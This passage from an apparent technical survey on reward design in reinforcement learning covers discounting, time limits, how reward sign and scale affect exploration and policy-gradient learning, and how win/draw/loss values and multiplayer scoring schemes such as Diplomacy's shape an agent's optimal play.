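The result can be the worst possible policy. Nota and Thomas built a task in which γ is 0 and the agent must use the same action probabilities everywhere. Action A gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100 on the first, second and third steps, and action B gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. A is better both by the first reward alone and by the total of all three. But the updates for the first two steps have equal weight, so the loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1, and the policy moves towards always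 choosing B, the worst policy by either measure. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in long tasks.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms from a popular software library, including PPO. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the original papers mentions the omission. An October 2026 revision clarifies that the proof covers the basic update and not every complete algorithm, since PPO and others modify that update. These methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) offers a partial answer by treating the update without the factor as an approximation to the undiscounted update, with an error at most proportional to 1 − γ. When γ = 1, the missing factor equals 1, so omitting it has no effect.

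### Games that end and games that someone stops

Checkmate ends a game. A training program that stops games at move 200 to save computing time only interrupts them, and a learning algorithm needs to know the difference. Many algorithms bootstrap, which means that they use their own estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. Pardo and colleagues recommend setting the target for a state's value to

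- r, if the game really ended
- r + γV(next state), otherwise, including when a time limit interrupted it.

If the limit is part of the task, as in a game played for a fixed number of turns, then reaching it is a real ending, and the agent should observe how much time remains. Without that information, two situations that look identical to the agent can have different values. In one example from "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning", an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it receives −1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, and an agent that can't observe the time remaining cannot learn it.

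They demonstrated the difference on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. A standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had no time to get there. A learner that was also given the remaining time stayed put then. A learner that bootstrapped at the limit went for the goal with the reward of 50, which is right if the limit exists only in training.

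The results also held on larger simulated control tasks. With PPO and ten runs per setting, agents that were shown the remaining time did better, most clearly at γ = 1, where the standard agent often failed badly. Hopper agents that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though they trained on episodes of only 200 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant gains from bootstrapping at the limit, especially for two simulated robots that often reached it.

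The 75-move rule ends a chess game, so a chess program's input should include the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A 200-move cap that exists only in training stops games that would otherwise continue. Scoring those games as draws teaches the program that a winning position at move 195 is worth almost nothing and that a losing side should stall. It is better to score them with the value estimate for the last position, if that estimate is reasonably accurate.

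Müller and Kudenko disagree with Khabibullaev and Dandekar about shaping at a time limit, and the same distinction largely settles the disagreement. If the limit is a real ending, the final potential should be zero. If the algorithm bootstraps at the limit, the potential should keep its usual value, because the learner's estimate for the last state is already lower by exactly that amount and the two cancel.

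## How the sign and scale of rewards affect learning algorithms

As with shaping, two rewards can share the same best policy but differ greatly in how long an algorithm takes to find it. With some algorithms, one of the two rewards may make the agent settle permanently on a bad policy. Sign and scale affect value-based learning, which estimates what each action is worth, differently from policy-gradient learning, which changes the probabilities of actions directly.

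### What Q-learning needs in order to converge

At each step Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, corrects its estimate by a fraction α of its error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, and α is the learning rate. If the program keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, the estimates converge to the true optimal values under three conditions:

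- The rewards are bounded, or at least have bounded variance.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, so that the estimate can recover from any starting point, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on does both.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The discount factor must also be below 1 unless the episodes end. None of these conditions depends on the sign of the rewards. When actions have no random effects, the learning rate can be 1, and *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimates then become exact after finitely many steps.

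The sign of rewards also does not appear in the usual measure of learning speed, the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best current bound on this number for a learner with a simulator that supplies one outcome for every state and action in each round. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is 1/(1 − γ) times the number of samples needed by a method that first builds a model of the environment. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as many.

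A simulator that covers every state and action removes the problem of exploration. But an agent that must move through its environment chooses what to try next using estimates that are still wrong, so the sign of the reward can greatly affect how it explores.

### Why a penalty makes an agent explore

In 1991 Steven Whitehead analysed Q-learning with a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 everywhere else, and all value estimates starting at 0. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every update leaves the estimates at 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one action over another and wanders at random. If random moves lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. For example, when 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance to the goal lead away from it, adding 50 steps of depth multiplies the expected time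 by roughly 23,000.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the difficulty disappears if the agent receives −1 for every action until it reaches the goal, with the estimates still starting at 0. Actions it has tried then have negative estimates while untried ones stay at 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-rated action keeps trying new actions.

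Consider an agent in a corridor of 20 squares with the goal at the far end. In the first square, the agent can only move forward. In every other square, one action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. With the goal reward, the agent needs 786,430 steps on average to first reach the goal. With the penalty, it needs at most 550, however it chooses between equally rated actions.

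The proof of the 550 limit assumes that γ and the learning rate are both 1. Write U(s) for the highest estimate in state s. The agent takes the action with estimate U(s) and replaces that estimate with −1 + U(s′), so the table's total changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s). Over many steps the U terms cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping, and when the agent reaches the goal the total has fallen by exactly the number of steps taken. But no entry can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal after taking that action. Those numbers of steps add up to 190 for the forward actions and 360 for the others, which gives the limit of 550.

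In general, the table has |A| × |S| entries for |A| actions and |S| states, and each entry can fall by at most |S|. This gives the bound of order |A||S|² that *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) attributes to Koenig and Simmons. If no two actions in a state have the same effect, there are at most about |S| actions per state, and the bound becomes |S|³.

No method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst-case order than n³, where n is the number of states. *Exploration with and without a Map*, a companion paper by Koenig and Simmons, describes an environment where every such method can need (n³ − n)/6 steps. Each state has an action leading to every earlier state and one leading to the next, and in the worst case the agent tries all the backward actions first. The paper also shows that learning a map can help in other environments,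 sometimes reducing the order from n³ to n².

Koenig and Simmons (1996) emphasize in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the initial estimates also works. The estimates should be optimistic, meaning they start at or above the true values. With a goal reward of 1, initial estimates of 1 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for an action that leads to an unexplored state drops to 0.9 once the agent tries it, so untried actions look better. With γ = 1, this fails in the same task because the tried action's estimate stays at 1.

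The penalty has the same effect as optimistic initial estimates. At γ = 0.95, a learner that receives −1 per step and starts with value estimates of 0 behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of 19 only at the goal and starts with estimates of 20. The first learner's estimates are always 20 lower, and adding 20 to each turns its update into the second learner's. No true value for the second learner exceeds 19, so its initial estimates make every untried action look better than it is.

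Sowerby and colleagues tested this on a chain of 60 states at γ = 0.95, counting how often the learner's highest-rated action was the right one. The penalty beat the goal reward, and so did a combination of −1 per step and +1 at the goal. The smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best was 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty. They think larger gaps help because estimation errors are less likely to change which action ranks highest. But in a table that starts at zero, multiplying the goal reward by 20 would widen the gap about as much without guiding exploration, so optimistic starting values are the better explanation here.

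Random exploration is a poor substitute for optimistic starting values. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) examines a task where such an agent, with value estimates that start at zero, needs exponentially many episodes with the goal reward but only polynomially many with potential-based shaping. With other starting values, the agent learns faster with the goal reward, so the paper attributes the speed to optimism rather than to the random actions.

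Even an optimistic agent may stop exploring before it has tried everything if it finds a good route early. Georgiev and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on a small maze with a penalty for each step, and ran every setting 100 times. A purely greedy agent took 0.17 seconds on average to find the lowest possible total penalty from the starting square, while an agent that moved at random took 1.28 seconds. But the greedy agent's estimates never became correct for all squares, whereas those of agents that explored 90 per cent of the time always did. On an open grid with a distant goal, the greedy agent also took longer than the random one to reach the goal for the first time.

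### Shifting the reward in deep Q-learning

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network whose outputs usually start near zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han et al., 2022) argues that the same relationship holds there. Adding b to every reward raises all the true values by b/(1 − γ) but leaves the network's initial outputs near zero. This is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and starting the outputs near −b/(1 − γ), so a negative b makes the network optimistic and a positive b makes it pessimistic. At γ = 0.99, for example, subtracting 0.5 from every reward is equivalent to starting the outputs near 50.

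Their experiments, with ten runs each, mostly followed this pattern. A shift of −0.5 improved DQN's exploration on Mountain Car and four small maze tasks. Offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions, needs a positive shift instead. The agent can't check whether an action missing from the log is as good as estimated, so such actions should look bad. Positive shifts improved two offline algorithms, and negative shifts hurt them.

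An exploration bonus can discourage exploration. Random Network Distillation adds a reward for unfamiliar situations, which it detects by measuring how badly one network predicts the output of another. This bonus is never negative, and at first it is high everywhere. DQN's estimate for an action it has tried includes the bonus, while its estimate for an untried action is still near zero, so it repeats what it has tried. DQN did worse with the bonus than without it, and subtracting a constant to make the bonus negative reversed the effect. Bonuses can work well when the algorithm takes them into account before the first visit. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves that in a navigation task whose size depends on two numbers, both set to 20, learning from the task reward alone takes more than a million steps on average, and that adding a bonus reduces this to 840.

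Sun and colleagues' equivalence has two limitations. First, the formula b/(1 − γ) holds only for endless episodes, so in a game, which ends, a negative shift has the same risks as a step penalty. Second, a table entry keeps its initial value until the agent tries that action, but a network shares its weights between states. Lowering the estimates for familiar states can therefore lower those for unfamiliar ones, and the optimism may disappear before the agent has acted on it.

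Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theory for choosing the size of the shift. For simulated robots, they avoided choosing a single value by training three value networks on the same experience, with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picking one network at random for each policy update. This method beat the standard algorithm, TD3, in all five tasks.

### Scale and the learning rate

If a table of value estimates starts at zero, multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every estimate and every temporal-difference error by 100. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so a greedy or ε-greedy agent behaves as before. Whitehead's version of Q-learning can instead choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature. Larger rewards then make it explore less, unless the designer raises T by the same factor.

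Neural networks lose this invariance because an error changes several layers at once. A simple example is a network whose output is the product of two weights. Both weights start at 0.5, and each update adds to each weight the learning rate times the error times the other weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a target of 1, the first error is 0.75, both weights rise to 0.54, and the output moves smoothly towards 1. With a target of 100, the first error is 99.75 and both weights jump to 5.5. The output is 30 after this first update, 1,922 after the second and about 63 million after the third. Dividing the learning rate by 100 makes learning stable again.

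Sun and colleagues make the same point for the policy in continuous control, where multiplying the rewards by k has no effect if one also divides the learning rate by k. Optimizers such as Adam do part of this automatically by dividing each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. That prevents the explosion, but an output that must reach 100 still has to change much more than one that must reach 1.

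Many programs use one network for both the policy and the value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. If the rewards are 100 times larger, the value errors are too, and the output weights that pass these errors back to the shared layers must also grow. The value estimate's influence on the shared layers can therefore grow roughly with the square of the reward scale, while the policy's grows only in proportion to it. Similarly, when a network trains on several games at once, the game with the largest scores dominates the updates. Common remedies are to clip the rewards or to normalize them within a group of attempts.

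### Adding 100 to every reward in policy-gradient learning

A policy-gradient update needs no initial guess about value. It raises or lowers the probability of the action just taken, in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and chooses A with probability p. The policy has one parameter θ, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Choosing A and receiving reward r gives an update of r(1 − p), and choosing B gives −rp. At equal probabilities, the updates are half the reward, with opposite signs:

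| Rewards for A and B | Update after A | Update after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | −50 | 0.25 | about 2,525 |
| 101 and 100, with 100.5 subtracted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the middle row, A is still better by 1, and the mean update is the same as in the first row, but the noise almost completely hides it. Averaging over about 40,000 actions would reduce the noise to its level for a single action in the first row.

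The number subtracted in the last row is a baseline. It can't change the mean update, because a constant b contributes p × b(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = 0. Here it removes the noise entirely. If A gives +0.5 and B gives −0.5 after subtraction, choosing A raises A's probability, and choosing B also raises it by lowering B's.

Multiplying rewards by a constant has a milder effect than adding a constant to them. Changing rewards of 1 and 0 to 100 and 0 multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by 100, so their ratio stays the same and dividing the learning rate by 100 cancels the change. Adding 100 to every reward creates noise that no choice of learning rate can cancel.

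### Getting stuck on an early choice

Noisy updates can do more than slow learning, because the agent collects its data by following its own policy, and one bad update changes the data it collects next. With rewards of 101 for A and 100 for B and a learning rate of 0.1, choosing B once reduces the probability of A from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Almost every later action is B, and its positive reward lowers A's probability a little further each time. The agent needs about 15,000 more actions to have a 50 per cent chance of trying A at least once.

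Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour and found that it can last forever with natural policy gradient. This method rescales each update by how strongly it affects the policy. For two actions, it moves θ by r/p after A and by −r/(1 − p) after B. They gave the two actions rewards of 1 and 0 and used a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that got stuck on the worse action was 5, 14 and 22 per cent, and it was largest at the highest learning rate.

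With a learning rate of 1, the agent can get stuck on the worse action. Starting from equal probabilities, it has a 50 per cent chance of picking that action first. If it does, the reward of 1 moves θ to −2, which lowers the better action's probability to 12 per cent. Picking the worse action a second time lowers it to 4.2 per cent, and a third time to 1.5 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of picking the worse action at each step gives a 41 per cent chance that the agent never picks the better one.

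All-negative rewards make the policy less likely to repeat the action it has just tried. With rewards of −1 and −2, choosing the better action first reduces its probability from 50 to 12 per cent. The agent then probably picks the worse action, which raises the probability of the better one to 57 per cent. This slows learning but makes the agent less likely to get stuck. If the baseline subtracted from the rewards is too high, Chung and colleagues still prove that the policy will at some point come arbitrarily close to always choosing the better action, but no longer that it will stay there.

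Researchers long valued baselines mainly for reducing variance. Chung and colleagues tested whether variance explains their benefit by shifting the minimum-variance baseline up and down by the same amount, which gives two baselines with equal variance. In a task with three actions and rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the second best. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed. That baseline could fall below 0.7, so the second-best action still had a positive reward after subtraction, and each time it was chosen it became more likely to be chosen again.

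Whether an agent can stay stuck on a poor action forever depends on the update rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a task with a single state and any number of actions, all with positive rewards. With natural policy gradient and no baseline, every action, however poor, has some chance of becoming the only one the agent ever takes. Ordinary policy gradient still approaches the best policy, with a probability of failure that goes to zero.

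The two-action formulas explain the difference. When the agent keeps choosing B, natural policy gradient moves θ by at least a fixed amount each time, so the probability of A shrinks exponentially and the chances of trying A add up to a finite number. The ordinary update contains a factor p that shrinks with the probability of A, so that probability falls only about as fast as 1/t after t steps. The chances then add up to infinity, and the agent is bound to try A eventually, although the example with rewards of 101 and 100 shows that this may take too long to be useful.

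Mei and colleagues showed that part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Without outside information about which action is best, any algorithm that can approach the optimum faster than a rate of 1/t has some chance of failing to find it. They suggest running several copies of such an algorithm from different random starts. Chung and colleagues instead suggest ensuring that the agent keeps sampling every action often enough. Mei and colleagues assumed noise-free rewards, but Chung and colleagues observed similar effects of the baseline in tasks with many states.

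The usual baseline is the value function, the policy's own expected return from the current state. Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the policy's average in that state. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it. As the policy comes to favour one action, the expected return approaches that action's reward, so the difference between them shrinks towards zero and pushes the policy less strongly towards that action.

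This protection depends on an accurate value estimate. PPO normally learns its value function from scratch. If the function's estimates start near zero while every return is around 100, early training is much like training without a baseline. Centring the returns near zero before training avoids this problem.

### When scale becomes part of the objective

In the cases so far, multiplying the rewards by a positive number can affect how an algorithm searches for the best policy, but not which policy is best. Many algorithms, however, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, which makes the best policy itself depend on the scale of the rewards. If the agent maximizes its expected value plus a temperature α times the entropy, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), a formula that Sun and colleagues also use.

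At a temperature of 1, if one of two actions is better by 1, the best policy chooses it 73 per cent of the time, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the gap to 10 and the share to 99.995 per cent. Dividing the temperature by 10 would have the same effect. A designer who raises the reward for a win from 1 to 10 without changing the temperature therefore makes the best policy much less random.

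Adding the same constant to the values of both actions cancels out of the formula, but the entropy bonus can itself favour long games if the algorithm counts future entropy as part of the return. With 30 legal moves, a completely random choice has an entropy of ln 30 ≈ 3.4. At a temperature of 0.01, this adds 0.034 per move, so a player could gain up to 3.4 over 100 random moves, more than three times the reward of 1 for a win. PPO usually adds the bonus only to the update for the current move, which encourages randomness without rewarding the entropy of future moves.

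The scale of rewards also affects how closely a penalty for leaving a reference policy keeps the agent to that policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q/β). For example, the reference policy might choose the better of two actions only 1 per cent of the time, with β equal to 1. Although the ranking of the actions is the same in both cases, a difference of 1 between their Q values raises this probability to 2.7 per cent, and a difference of 10 raises it to 99.6 per cent.

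*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form for agents that learn from reward and punishment separately. It multiplies the values by a factor η, which has the same effect as changing the reward scale, and adds a separate temperature only for collecting data. A designer can set this temperature high early in training, so that the agent explores by choosing almost uniformly, and lower it later without changing the objective.

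## Assigning numbers to win, draw and loss

A game that can end in a win, a draw or a loss seems to need three rewards, and designers have chosen many different values for them. *Pgx* (2023), a collection of game simulators for reinforcement learning, gives a chess player +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a chess network with the usual tournament scores of 1, ½ and 0. Football leagues give 3, 1 or 0 points.

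If there is no discounting and no other reward, only one number matters. Call the three rewards W, D and L. The probabilities of the three results add up to 1, so the expected return is

L + (W − L) × [P(win) + d × P(draw)], where d = (D − L)/(W − L).

L and W − L are the same for every policy, so only the expression in square brackets affects which policy is best. The draw value d is the worth of a draw on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1.

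| Win, draw, loss | Draw value d |
|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | ½ |
| 1, ½, 0 | ½ |
| 3, 1, −1 | ½ |
| 3, 1, 0 | ⅓ |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

The third row shows how many beads MENACE, a matchbox machine that played noughts and crosses, gained or lost after each game. The best policy under these numbers is the same as under either of the codings above them.

### When to gamble on a win

A gamble that wins with probability p and otherwise loses is worth p on this scale, and a certain draw is worth d, so a player should take the gamble when p is greater than d. The break-even chance is d, and the continuity axiom of Bowling and colleagues requires such a chance to exist. If the gamble can also end in a draw, the player should take it when wins make up more than a fraction d of the decisive results.

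Suppose a football team is level with ten minutes left, and an all-out attack would win the match 40 per cent of the time and lose it 60 per cent. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, d is ½ and the team should settle for the draw. With 3 points for a win, d is ⅓ and it should attack. English football moved from 2 points to 3 in 1981 to encourage attacking play.

*VAM* (2026) compared such choices in training language models to play chess. It took the probabilities of each result from Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and tried three rewards for a move: the expected score, P(win) + ½P(draw); P(win) alone; and the move's rank among the legal moves by expected score. The first two can give different best moves. A move that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise draws has an expected score of 0.70. Another that wins 50 per cent, draws 10 per cent and loses 40 per cent has an expected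 score of only 0.55, but a higher P(win). Ranking moves by expected score keeps the same best move, but doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses the game.

The right draw value depends on the player's goal, so it can change from game to game. A player who leads a match by one point with one game left needs only a draw, so d is 1. For the opponent, who must win to level the match, d is 0.

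The value of a draw can also rise during a game relative to playing on. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language models revised chess engines after games against Stockfish, and a game that reached 300 plies (moves by either side) scored 0, like a loss. After a game ended that way, Claude Fable 5 made its engine value a draw at 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) at ply 170, rising to 900 at ply 280. The score for a draw hadn't changed, but playing on was worth less as the limit approached, because an engine that is a rook ahead with 20 plies left will often fail to give mate in time.

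Claude Opus 5 made its engine score a draw as a 120-centipawn lead whenever the engine was behind by 250 centipawns or more. Any sensible evaluation already scores a draw above a lost position. The extra value makes the engine choose a draw even over a line it evaluates as a pawn ahead, which lowers its average score unless it overrates such lines.

### Two draw values that add to 1

In self-play the opponent also maximises a reward, so there are two draw values, d₁ and d₂. After a decisive game the players' rewards add up to 1, and after a draw they add up to d₁ + d₂. The game is constant-sum, meaning that the rewards add up to the same total whatever the result, only if

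d₁ + d₂ = 1.

The essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out that multiplying one player's utilities by 100 leaves the game the same, even though the sum is no longer constant. Rescaling can make the sum constant only if all outcomes lie on a straight line with a negative slope when each axis shows one player's utility. A win for the first player is at (1, 0), a loss at (0, 1) and a draw at (d₁, d₂). These points lie on one line only if d₁ + d₂ = 1, so changing the units doesn't help when the draw values add up to anything else.

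By the gamble rule, if the draw values add up to less than 1, both players prefer some gambles to a draw, namely those where the first player's chance of winning is between d₁ and 1 − d₂. If the values add up to more than 1, both players prefer a draw to some gambles. Either way, the players share an interest, so the game isn't purely competitive.

Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved a more general version in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*. They call a two-player game strictly competitive if, whenever both players change their strategies, which may include random choices, one player's expected payoff rises and the other's falls, or neither changes. Every such game can be made zero-sum by multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Robert Aumann had stated this without proof, and they knew of no earlier proof. The proof is difficult because their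 assumption covers only the gambles that players can create by randomising independently, whereas the argument above allows any gamble.

Armageddon chess, a tie-break in which Black wins the match if the game is drawn, meets the condition because d is 0 for White and 1 for Black, which add up to 1. Scoring 3/1/0 for both players does not, because their draw values add up to only ⅔. Two players who take turns winning get 3 points each over two games, but only 2 each if they draw both. Both players prefer a decisive game to a draw when each has more than a ⅓ chance of winning it.

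A designer who wants fewer draws in self-play can keep the game constant-sum by setting d to ⅓ for one player and ⅔ for the other. The program should then play both roles and receive its current draw value as an input. If the opponents are fixed programs, the game doesn't need to be constant-sum, because their rewards don't affect training.

### What a constant sum guarantees

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. One player has a strategy, possibly random, that secures at least this value on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that keeps the first player's average from exceeding it. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2020) notes that every Nash equilibrium strategy in such a game provides this guarantee. A program that plays an equilibrium strategy and takes each side equally often will therefore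 at least break even on average against any opponent.

A small example shows how 3/1/0 removes the guarantee. Two equal players each secretly choose a sharp or a solid opening. If both choose sharp, each wins half the games. Otherwise, every game is a draw. With 1/½/0, every combination is worth ½ to each player. With 3/1/0, two sharp openings are worth 1.5 points to each player and every other combination is worth 1. Both playing sharp and both playing solid are equilibria with different payoffs, so the game no longer has a single value. A player who chooses sharp and expects 1.5 points gets only 1 if the opponent chooses solid, even though that choice also leaves the opponent with only 1.

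Finding an equilibrium is also harder without a constant sum. Known algorithms can find one for two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the game. For other games the problem is PPAD-hard, and researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm exists.

A constant sum also lets a chess program store one value per position and compute the other player's value from it, by flipping the sign if the sum is zero. Miłosz and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1 instead, so if the position after a move is worth v to the opponent, it is worth 1 − v to the player who made the move.

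This calculation goes wrong if both players have a draw value of ⅓. Suppose the program scores any drawn position as ⅓ for the player to move. When its own move produces stalemate, it subtracts from 1 once and values the draw at ⅔. When the opponent's reply produces stalemate, it subtracts twice and values the draw at ⅓. If the alternative were to win half the time and lose the other half, the program would therefore stalemate the opponent but avoid being stalemated.

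Miłosz and colleagues train a network that outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and they swap the win and loss probabilities when the turn passes. These probabilities don't depend on the rewards, so a program can store them and apply each player's own draw value. Its search must then choose each move by its value to the player making it, without assuming that what hurts one player helps the other.

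### How discounting separates the codings

The codings +1/0/−1 and 1/½/0 both put a draw halfway between a loss and a win, but they are not equivalent when rewards are discounted. The second coding is the first with every reward halved and ½ added at the end of the game. With discount factor γ, the added ½ is worth ½γᵀ at the start of a game that lasts T moves, so its value depends on the game's length.

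With rewards of +1/0/−1 for a win, draw and loss, a decisive game that ends after T moves is worth γᵀ to the winner and −γᵀ to the loser, and a draw is worth 0 to both. The two returns always sum to 0, and the loser gains by delaying defeat. With 1/½/0, a loss is worth 0 however late it comes, so the loser gains nothing by delaying it. The two returns now sum to γᵀ, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.82 after 20 moves and 0.13 after 200, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

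The second coding also makes early draws too attractive. At γ = 0.99, a draw now is worth 0.5, which is more than a certain win 69 moves later, since 0.99⁶⁹ is slightly below 0.5. With +1/0/−1, a draw is worth 0 whenever it comes, so a certain win is always better. The gamble threshold also stays at ½ if the win and the loss would come equally late.

Discounting can distort the program's choices even when the game is zero-sum. With rewards of +1/0/−1 and γ = 0.99, a certain loss after 200 moves is worth −0.134, while a plan that draws half the time and loses after 20 moves the other half is worth −0.409, so the program chooses the certain loss. It would choose the second plan only if the chance of a draw were above about 84 per cent.

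A step penalty on both players breaks the constant sum. If the penalty is c per move and each player makes T moves, their returns in a +1/0/−1 game add up to −2cT, so both benefit from a shorter game. At c = 0.005, two equally strong players each get a return of 0 from an immediate draw, but average −0.5 if they play on for 100 moves each, so both prefer the draw. Giving the opponent a reward equal to each player's penalty would restore the zero sum, but the rewards and penalties cancel out if both players make the same number of moves.

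### Winning by more or winning more often

Many games end with a score as well as a result, and it may seem natural to reward the margin. Suppose a player can choose between a certain win by 1 point and a gamble that wins by 20 points 60 per cent of the time and loses by 5 otherwise. The gamble's expected margin is

0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10.

Suppose a program can choose between a certain win by 1 point and a gamble that wins by 20 points 60 per cent of the time and loses by 5 points otherwise. A program that maximises its expected margin chooses the gamble and loses 40 per cent of its games. It would do so at any winning chance p above 24 per cent, because 20p − 5(1 − p) exceeds 1 when p exceeds 0.24. A program rewarded only for winning takes the certain win.

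The margin is zero-sum, since each player's margin is the negative of the other's. The minimax guarantee therefore still holds, but it applies to the number of points, not to how often the program wins.

Rewarding only the result also has a disadvantage, because a program that is sure to win gets the same reward for winning by 30 points as by 1, and one that is sure to lose gains nothing by keeping the score close. A designer who cares about the margin can break such ties with a small bonus of w per point of margin. In the example, the gamble adds 9 points of margin but lowers the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the certain win remains better as long as 9w is below 0.4. On a Go board with 361 intersections, two final margins can differ by at most about 722 points, so a bonus of 0.00001 per point can't make the program give up more than about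 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. KataGo, a strong Go program, includes both the score and the result in its objective.

Bonuses awarded at a threshold can give opponents a shared interest. Many rugby competitions give 4 points for a win and 2 for a draw, plus 1 for scoring at least four tries and 1 for losing by seven points or fewer. A match with a winner can therefore give the two teams from 4 to 7 points in total. When each team has three tries late in a match that is already decided, both gain if they let each other score another try.

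### Three or more players

Games with more players have more possible results, and more of their values matter. In a four-player race that awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, second place is worth ⅔ of a win and third place ⅓. A player who is sure of second place should risk finishing last only if the chance of winning is above ⅔. If only first place earns points, any chance of winning justifies the risk. Under that scheme, a player who can no longer win has no reason to prefer one move over another, even when its moves decide who wins.

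Joint winners should normally split the reward for winning. If two players tie for first and each receives ½, the total remains 1. If each receives the full 1, the total rises to 2, and the two leaders can do better by arranging a tie than by competing.

The board game Diplomacy shows how much the division matters. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. The remaining players can also agree to a draw. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the two most common ways to score one. Draw-size scoring divides the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring gives player i a share of

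Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where C is a player's number of centres. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) used a third method in training a program called DipNet, and divided the reward in proportion to the number of centres. Suppose three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres:

| Scoring of a draw | 17 centres | 10 centres | 7 centres | Leader's share if the second player takes the third's centres |
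|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Proportional | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sum-of-squares | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

When the second player eliminates the third, the leader gains under draw-size scoring but loses under sum-of-squares scoring, where it should therefore protect the third player. The leader's share is also what it receives from a draw, so risking everything for an outright win is worthwhile only if its chance of winning exceeds that share, which is 33, 50 or 66 per cent depending on the scoring.

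DipNet's full reward was the average of this final reward, scaled to 34 points, and a running reward of +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each centre lost. Without discounting, the running rewards add up to the player's net gain in centres. For a player who started with 3, an outright win with 18 centres is worth 24.5, a draw with 17 is worth 15.5 and elimination is worth −1.5. The draw value is 17/26, or about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the final reward alone. The running reward therefore makes the leader more cautious about trying to win.

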